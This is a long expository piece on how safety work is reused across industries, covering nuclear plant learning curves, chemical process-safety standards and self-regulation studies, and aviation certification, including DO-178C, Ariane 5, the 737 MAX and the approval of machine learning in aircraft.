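Repetition has helped more in running nuclear plants than in building them. Joskow and Rozanski (1977), in *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*, studied learning in plant operation when most large reactors were only a few years old. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, compared France with the United States and found that experience significantly improved how well plants ran. French plants benefited from standard designs and from having several reactors on most sites. American plants incurred what Lester and McCabe call a sizable performance penalty, because the country had several types of reactor and its many small utilities built relatively few sites with more than one reactor.

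Identical designs and a shared site would both make lessons easier to reuse. When two identical reactors stand side by side, the same staff can learn from a problem at one and apply the lesson to the other the next day. If the reactors differ, somebody first has to work out whether the lesson applies.

Better performance did not make French plants cheaper to run. Grubler found that operating costs stayed at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour from 1984, in 1998 prices, rather than falling with experience. He thinks this stability is impressive because France relied so heavily on nuclear power that its reactors had to vary their output with demand, which is less efficient than running at full power.

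Almost all this evidence is about whole plants. A reactor's cost includes concrete, steel, turbines and the wages of thousands of workers, so the cost of a hazard study or an emergency procedure is hard to pick out from the total. None of these studies measures how much a second plant saves by reusing a safety procedure from the first.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque included two safety indicators in their 2012 analysis of French reactors. The first was the number of automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year's running), which averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.18 to 1.4. The second was the share of a plant's possible output lost to unplanned problems, which averaged about 7%. Later reactors in a series tended to do better on these measures, and reactors with better scores tended to cost more. Repeating a design may therefore have improved safety even where it did little to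 reduce cost, although newer reactors could have done better for other reasons, such as more reliable equipment.

The reactor figures are at least a reason for caution about how far repetition lowers costs. In the hypothetical case of 20 companies sharing a procedure, the twentieth company's cost of adapting and checking it fell to 0.19 million with the aircraft learning curve. With the reactor curve, it would fall only to 0.34 million. Even that assumes the companies pass on everything they learn, which the reactor builders apparently did not.

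### France's next series

EDF's recent experience suggests that a builder can also lose what it has learned. The audited figures date its last pair of N4 reactors to 2002. In 2007, it began work at Flamanville on a new design, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), which it expected to finish in 54 months for €3.2 billion. *French Lessons*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, says the reactor has taken 17 years and more than €23 billion and is still not running at full power. The two sums may not be in the same year's prices, but inflation can't explain a sevenfold increase.

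ITIF blames a needlessly complex design, poor management and a workforce that has to start over whenever orders stop. It adds that nobody in France thinks regulation is the only obstacle. EDF was trying a new design with a partly new workforce, so a single project can't show how much each of these contributed.

France is now returning to building reactors in series. It has ordered six of a simplified design, the EPR2, and may order eight more, with EDF in charge throughout. If the 8% saving per doubling held, the sixth would cost about 20% less than the first and the fourteenth about 28% less. These savings are useful but small beside the overrun at Flamanville, so the price of the series will depend mostly on how well construction of the first reactor goes. ITIF also warns that committing so many reactors to one design before anyone has built it could be expensive.

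There is no construction record yet to test this. pv magazine's *France's top audit body questions feasibility of EDF's nuclear plans* (February 2025) reported that the Cour des Comptes considered the programme's profitability unknown and that EDF still had no final cost estimate.

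## How chemical plants share methods through written standards

Reactor builders hoped to save money by repeating a whole design. Chemical plants vary too much for that, so their owners mostly share written rules for equipment and written methods for finding and controlling hazards.

### From an accident to a standard

The 1905 explosion of an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton led to the ASME boiler code. The boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and burning coals set fire to the collapsed building. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, the disaster led Massachusetts to set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published the state's boiler laws in 1908.

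In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a code that every state could use. Invention & Technology reports that volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies wrote it. Their chairman had served on the Massachusetts board, so the committee could draw on the state's earlier work. ASME published the first edition in 1915, ten years after the explosion, as a single small 114-page book. The code has since grown to 28 books, 12 of them about nuclear plants.

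Standards bodies still work in much the same way, with more formal steps. Someone proposes a change, often after an accident. A committee then drafts the text and votes on it. Its members represent different interests so that no one group can control the result. The public can also comment on drafts of American National Standards, which now include the boiler code. The committee must consider and reply to each objection, but consensus requires only broad agreement, not unanimity.

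A standard is voluntary until someone with power over the user requires it. A state can write it into law, an insurer can refuse to cover a boiler that doesn't comply, and a customer can put it in a contract.

Revision times vary widely. ASME issues a new edition of the boiler code every two years, and between editions it can publish a "code case", which allows a new material or method before the main text changes. American National Standards normally come up for review every five years, though the committee may leave the text unchanged. The IEC took 15 years, from 2001 to 2016, to replace the first edition of its standard for hazard and operability studies.

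A regulator that copies a particular edition of a standard can fall further behind. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose the reactive chemicals for its 1992 process safety rule from a list that the National Fire Protection Association published 17 years earlier, in 1975.

### What a hazard study records

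The team for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) usually includes a process engineer, an instrument engineer, someone who operates the plant, a leader who runs the meetings and a secretary who records them. For each vessel or section of pipe, the team combines guide words such as "no" and "more" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure, and discards the combinations that make no sense.

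Suppose a reactor produces heat, and cooling water runs through a jacket around it. Part of the team's record might look like this.

| Guide word | Departure from the design | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No cooling water | Pump stops | Reactor overheats and may burst | Alarm and relief valve | Consider an automatic cut-off for the feed |
| Less | Too little cooling water | Filter partly blocked | Temperature creeps up | Flow meter | Inspect the filter monthly |
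| As well as | Water gets into the reactor | Jacket wall corrodes | Water may react with an ingredient | None | Test how the ingredient reacts with water |

Each action goes to a named person with a deadline. Another company can use the same guide words and columns, but not the entries, because they depend on the particular pump, filter and ingredients. Most of the expense is the team's time, which every plant has to spend for itself, so the expense for each plant hardly falls when more plants use the method.

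The findings can also go out of date at the plant that produced them. If an engineer changes the pump or a manager buys a different ingredient, someone has to reconsider the affected rows. The OSHA rule requires companies to review such changes before making them, and to update and revalidate the whole hazard analysis at least every five years.

Guide words prompt people to ask questions, but someone in the room has to know enough to answer them. If nobody suspects that the ingredient reacts with water, the team may never write the third row. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents for the US government, looked at 167 incidents involving uncontrolled reactions and found some information about causes for only a fifth of them. In more than 60% of that smaller group, companies had identified or evaluated the hazards poorly.

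### How much protection is enough

A hazard study shows what could go wrong, and layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often it would. The analyst starts with the frequency of the event that sets off an accident and multiplies it by the chance that each barrier fails:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, so f₀ is 0.1 a year. An operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the reaction 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The reactor then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 10⁻⁵ a year, it needs one more barrier that cuts this frequency at least tenfold. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and they may not if they share a part or a power supply.

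The company might add an automatic system that cuts off the feed when the reactor gets too hot. Two IEC standards cover systems of this kind. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry and matters most to the firms that make the equipment, while IEC 61511 is for the companies that design and run process plants. Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that rarely has to act, the levels are:

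| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A tenfold reduction is the minimum for SIL 1, so a SIL 1 cut-off would be enough. The level applies to the whole function, which here consists of a temperature sensor, a controller and a valve. If any of them fails, the function fails, so their chances of failure roughly add up. With chances of 0.02 for the sensor, 0.001 for the controller and 0.05 for the valve, the total is 0.071, or about 1 in 14. That would reduce the frequency of a burst to about 7 in a million a year, just inside the target.

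The valve's chance of failing depends partly on how often the plant tests it. When a fault stays hidden until the next test, the average chance of failure is roughly λT/2, where λ is the number of failures a year and T is the number of years between tests. A valve that jams once in 50 years has a λ of 0.02. If the plant tests it every five years, its chance of failing is 0.05. Annual testing lowers that to 0.01 and the total for the cut-off to 0.031. If the plant instead kept the five-year interval and bought a certified sensor that fails a tenth as often, the total would fall only to 0.053. The plant therefore still has to do its own testing, even when the manufacturer supplies evidence about a component.

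Companies often take failure rates from shared tables, because no single plant has enough failures to calculate reliable rates of its own. A valve that handles a sticky liquid may jam far more often than the listed rate. The method works to the nearest factor of ten, which allows for some of this difference. It can't compensate for a hazard that the earlier study missed, because the analyst never calculates a frequency for it.

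### Who pays, who writes and who checks

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped in Bhopal, India, and soon killed an estimated 2,000 people. The following year, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, whose guidance covers many subjects, including layer-of-protection analysis. Manufacturers, government bodies and research groups sponsor the Center, and engineers from member companies do much of the writing. Splitting the cost this way eases the free-rider problem. The Center does not inspect plants to check whether they follow its advice.

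OSHA's process safety management rule (OSHA, 1992) took effect in May 1992. It applies to processes that hold more than a set quantity of any of 137 listed chemicals or of certain flammable substances. The company must collect information about the process, analyse its hazards, write operating procedures, train its workers, maintain its equipment and investigate incidents. For the hazard analysis, it can choose a HAZOP or one of several other methods. Government inspectors can check compliance, but the company must also audit itself every three years, so in practice it does most of the checking.

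Other regulators reused OSHA's rule. States that run their own workplace safety programmes had to adopt a rule at least as effective, normally within six months, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management*. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to protect people outside the plant, and according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* it based the strictest tier of requirements on OSHA's.

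The best-known cost figures are forecasts that OSHA made when it proposed the rule in 1990. The Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported an expected cost of $637.7 million a year for about 28,000 plants, or roughly $23,000 each. OSHA estimated the economic benefits at $404.5 million, which it said excluded insurance savings and productivity gains. It expected the rule to prevent about 200 deaths and 720 injuries and illnesses a year. These forecasts are weak evidence of what the final rule cost or prevented, because OSHA made them for its own proposal.

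According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026), the number of accidents that plants had to report under the EPA's programme fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The EPA cites this as a sign that its older rules worked well enough. But the count has no comparison group, so the fall could also come from better equipment or a change in the number of plants.

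In February 2026 the EPA used those figures to support a proposal to undo much of its 2024 rule, including most or all of the requirements for outside audits. It was the fourth proposed revision in ten years, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The proposal would also drop the requirement for a "gap analysis", which compares a plant with recognised good engineering practice. This matters most at old plants, whose builders may have followed an earlier edition of a standard.

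### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself. In the late 1980s its main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it could decide by how much. It also assessed its own progress, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

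In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that companies file with the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

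Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected for their size and type of business. They also improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. That test was weak because most members joined at the start and stayed, so few companies changed status. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it held them back.

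The results for accidents look better than those for emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies chose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The study therefore looked at companies that had joined under pressure from pollution regulators, assuming that this pressure didn't affect accidents directly. By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a figure of only 0.66, which would be a cut of about 15% from the same starting point. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

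The same two researchers found the opposite for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reports that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people, so the company has more reason to follow shared procedures that prevent explosions.

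Critics of the programme blamed the lack of outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how a campaign group telephoned 192 members' facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and of those, 17% answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not carry out audits. From 2005 it required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

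*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members' and non-members' facilities, 1,136 in all, from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. The 2014 paper had cited an early draft of the emissions study as evidence that certification reduced pollution, but the published version does not support that claim.

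Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. There may also have been little left to gain, since the 2014 paper found that members no longer had a significant safety advantage between 1995 and 2010. Or the auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified a company's management system, and a company can have all the required procedures without achieving much with them. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can on the nuclear plants that INPO inspects. Certification brought in outside auditors, but a company that did poorly did not necessarily face a penalty.

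Companies had other reasons to belong. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A shared programme can evidently protect an industry's reputation whether or not it makes the plants safer. If it also reduces inspections, members need to be safer for some other reason, and the evidence that they are is mixed.

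### Dangerous reactions outside the lists

The OSHA rule's list of chemicals makes it easy for a company to tell whether the rule applies, but it leaves out many chemicals involved in deadly reactions. The Chemical Safety Board's 167 incidents took place in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, and 48 of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither the OSHA rule nor the EPA rule covered.

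OSHA had picked its reactive chemicals by taking those rated 3 or 4 on the fire association's instability scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Only 38 of the 137 chemicals on its list were there because they were highly reactive. The EPA chose its chemicals for being toxic or flammable and didn't consider reactivity. In the Board's sample, just 10% of incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4. About 60% involved chemicals that the association had not rated or had rated 0, meaning no special hazard.

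The problem was mainly that OSHA had used the ratings as safety evidence outside the conditions they were designed for. They were meant to help emergency crews, who need to know whether a drum might explode beside them, and they mostly describe a chemical on its own at ordinary temperatures. A plant operator also needs to know what happens when the chemical gets hot or mixes with something else, and 36% of the incidents came from incompatible substances.

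A longer list wouldn't solve the problem. The fire association's standard covered 325 substances, which can form 52,650 pairs, and more than 200,000 chemicals appear on official lists around the world. Temperature, quantity and impurities also affect the hazard.

More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards that chemists had already described in public literature, and free or inexpensive tools could have identified some of them without a laboratory test. The shared rules did not make companies look up what was known, and the companies that the Board surveyed generally didn't use those tools. They shared basic safety sheets but seldom their detailed test results, and no public database collected the lessons from reactive accidents.

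The Board therefore asked OSHA to cover combinations of chemicals and the conditions inside a process, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off. It also wanted companies to examine reactive hazards explicitly in every hazard analysis. Part of the rule would then be a method instead of a list, so it could apply to a chemical that nobody had thought to list. This would cost companies more, because they would have to investigate their own processes to find out whether the rule applied.

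At a public meeting in 2002, a representative of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, said that voluntary guidance and better training were the best way to prevent reactive chemical incidents, EHS Today reported. EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003) reported that a year after the Board made its recommendations, neither agency had decided whether to accept them. OSHA did more to publicise the dangers, but the Board replied that the standard still needed revision, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*.

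## How aircraft parts and designs are approved once and used again

Chemical companies mostly share methods, so each plant still has to study its own hazards. Aviation companies can also share finished safety work, because a manufacturer builds many copies of one design and often installs the same seat, radio or operating system in several designs. The regulator examines a design or part once and records its conditions of use. Later applicants cite that approval and show that their own use meets those conditions.

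### Whole aircraft and single parts

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer agrees with the regulator on which rules the design has to meet, then shows compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. In the United States, the FAA lists the approved limits, such as maximum weight and speed, on a data sheet that goes with the certificate. Each aircraft later built to that design needs only a check that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, because the agency doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything.

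A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can ask the FAA to amend the design's existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under the "changed product rule", the parts of the aircraft affected by a significant change normally have to meet current rules, while the rest can stay under the older ones. The manufacturer can also follow an older rule where meeting the current one would be impractical or add little to safety. A design can therefore stay on one certificate for decades. The FAA first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967 and added the 737 MAX to the same certificate 50 years later.

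The FAA approves individual parts through technical standard orders (TSOs). Each one sets a minimum standard for a type of part, such as a seat or an altimeter, and a company whose part meets it may make and sell the part as approved. An aircraft manufacturer that buys an approved seat doesn't have to repeat the seat's tests, but it must show that the seat suits its aircraft, for instance that the floor will hold it in a crash. An operating system can't get a TSO approval because, as Aviation Today explained, the orders apply to avionics functions and the hardware that performs them.

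### Software under DO-178C

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, and developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
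| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

One objective is that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Others set how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level A, as at level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, but they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies the brakes when the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot presses a pedal or automatic braking is on. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome. This kind of testing is expensive, and there is little evidence of how many extra faults it finds.

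### What the second user can skip

In 2004 the FAA issued AC 20-148, its guidance on reusable software components, so that developers could carry this evidence from one company's project to another's. Until then, a developer had to repeat the work for each project or trace its data back to an earlier approval and justify using it again. The guidance is still active, although the FAA wrote it for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard.

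The developer claims full, partial or no credit for each objective. It also lists its assumptions and the work left for the buyer. For example, it may assume that the buyer will use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. A buyer that uses a different compiler loses the credit for every objective that depended on that assumption.

The FAA accepts the component only after approving an aircraft or a piece of equipment that contains it. The FAA then writes an acceptance letter that later users can cite. If the component is unchanged and raises no new concern, the work divides roughly as follows.

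| Subject | What the second user can skip | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code | A further FAA review of the data | Confirm that the developer's assumptions hold |
| Testing | Tests for which the developer has full credit | Test timing, memory use and integration on its own hardware |
| Known faults | Compiling the list | Work out whether any of them matters on its aircraft |
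| Past service | Nothing | Look for safety problems since the first approval |
| The complete system | Nothing | Meet every remaining objective and assess the system's safety |

The developer must keep a list of its buyers, and buyers must report problems to the developer and to the regulator. When one manufacturer finds a fault, the others can then learn of it and check their own copies of the same code. The developer can keep its source code from buyers by placing it in escrow, as long as regulators can inspect it. This lets competitors rely on the same evidence without seeing the design behind it.

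Companies have obtained acceptance letters for quite different products. Aviation Week reported one for an operating system from LynuxWorks, which expected it to save customers time and money. LynuxWorks had a product to sell, so its claim is weak evidence of how much buyers save. *Jeppesen earns FAA acceptance for electronic charts integration toolkit* (Wood, 2009) reported another for software that adds electronic charts to navigation systems.

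### The nuclear versions

US nuclear regulation has a close equivalent of the type certificate. The NRC can review a complete reactor design and certify it by issuing a rule. A utility that wants to build the reactor cites the certification, and opponents normally can't reopen the questions it settled. The utility must still show that its site falls within the design's assumptions, such as the strongest earthquake the reactor must withstand, and that the finished plant matches the design. Topical reports are more like reusable software components, since each covers a single subject.

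Reactor design certifications differ from aircraft type certificates mainly in how often they are used. A type certificate can cover thousands of aircraft, whereas only two reactors of the certified AP1000 design operate in the United States, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Certifying a reactor design also saves money only on repeated reviews, not on construction.

### How much a good record proves

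Companies often want to reuse a part because it has worked for years without trouble. Suppose that it fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then:

e^(−λT)

If a part runs for T hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5%. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 per hour.

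For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is a probability of less than 1 in a billion per hour. Showing from service experience alone that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

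They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure, after T hours without one, is:

T/(T + t)

Without prior knowledge of its reliability, a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but it has to be very strong. For example, an observer who wants to show that a program will probably run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

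In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years on average to see one failure. They thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait would be about 114,000 years.

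Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose programmers corrected each fault when it was found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, roughly a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier record no longer counts as evidence.

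A developer's record on other projects is even weaker evidence. If a method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

A system that rarely has to act can be tested in less time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their target takes only about 1.3 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. But the tester then has to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini also found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels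 used in chemical plants, still disagreed about what following it proves.

DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software to meet and relies on evidence of careful development and testing. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that under this approach regulators require extreme reliability but accept evidence that can't establish it. Others have used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that a regulator can't reasonably demand a measurement that nobody can make. Designers can also depend less on the software. Under British nuclear guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants have separate safeguards.

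All these calculations are valid only if the part is used in the same way and under the same conditions as before. Even billions of trouble-free hours are weak evidence of how a part will perform in a different kind of vehicle.

### Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how a feature of the inertial reference software that was harmless on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5. The software aligned the measuring system before lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this function kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, engineers could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

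During flight, the function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number always stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

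The engineers had looked for errors of this type and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left this variable unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. They had also designed each unit to shut down after any error. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over, but not for a software fault that both units share.

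The assumption that horizontal speed early in the flight would stay within Ariane 4's range no longer held for Ariane 5. The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that path.

According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have caught the fault. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They did so partly for sound technical reasons and partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

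The Board also said that every critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits. The FAA's letters for reusable software now include such a statement, and its guidance warns developers about functions that the first user needed but later users don't.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, the pilot James Albright (2019) says Boeing relied on MCAS to avoid needing a new type certificate or extra pilot training.

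Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the familiar fault of a tail moving when it shouldn't and follow the existing 737 procedure. Following FAA guidance, it also assumed they would respond within three seconds. It therefore rated a mistaken activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and let MCAS depend on a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

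On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. A misaligned sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS kept pushing it down. The crew were handling several other warnings at the same time, and their manuals did not describe MCAS. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

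Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The pilots took longer to respond than the three seconds Boeing had assumed, and Boeing hadn't considered the effect of repeated MCAS activations. The old procedure was for a tail that kept moving, but MCAS moved it, stopped and then started again.

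A simulator test would probably have exposed the problem if Boeing had fed in a false sensor reading, let MCAS activate repeatedly, and watched how ordinary crews responded. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had instead tested how pilots responded to the tail movement alone, without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

The Indonesian report found that problems with maintenance, pilot reporting and oversight contributed to the crash, along with the design. It gave 89 findings and no single cause (Bellamy, 2019), and listed nine contributing factors (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Albright worries that blaming the aircraft draws attention away from poor pilot training. Better training might have saved one or both flights, but Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that existing training was enough.

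### What changed after the MAX

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once for each high-nose event, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. An international panel of regulators had also criticised how the FAA assessed modified aircraft. The panel wanted the agency to consider how each change affected the whole aircraft, instead of examining the changed parts separately.

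In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots. When a manufacturer makes a significant change, its safety assessment must cover the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic response times. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it lets those employees approve a critical system.

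The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had kept an older system on the MAX, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for approval as the deadline approached. Congress exempted them and instead required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing reasonably argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same alerts, but Ariane's engineers had also kept an old feature to keep their software common.

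Other parts of the law have taken years to carry out. In 2024 the FAA updated its rules for safety assessments and issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing risks, with full compliance due in 2027. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

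A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The FAA-approved design called for the bolts, so the failure was in production. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for the MAX. In September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. At the end of 2025 the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified, and Boeing expected approval in 2026.

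### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators now have to decide how to approve software that learns from examples. A company might train a neural network to find the runway in camera pictures. Programmers can't write complete requirements for what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so the training pictures serve as part of the requirements. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace code to requirements, but nobody can do this for any single number in the finished network.

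DO-178C's coverage tests don't help much either. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture may exercise nearly all the code. The tests could reach full coverage without showing whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk. Following DO-178C can still show that the program performs the network's calculations correctly, but someone also has to show that the network learned what it was meant to.

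The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine-learning applications in aviation. It sorts them into three groups by how much they take over from people: tools that assist a pilot, systems that share the work, and systems that act largely on their own. The second edition, from 2024, covers the first two groups. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent those conditions. They must then check how well the trained network performs on data it hasn't seen. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a formal proposal based on this work.

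SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write a common standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts cover machine-learning systems that finish training before installation. A fixed network can have a part number and listed conditions of use, like any other component. If it kept learning in service, the aircraft would soon be flying with software that the regulator had never examined.

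Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say in *Catastrophic Liability* that the FAA's roadmap treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, while EASA's asks for systems that people can understand and override. Kierans and colleagues doubt that current liability rules are enough to deal with a catastrophic AI failure.

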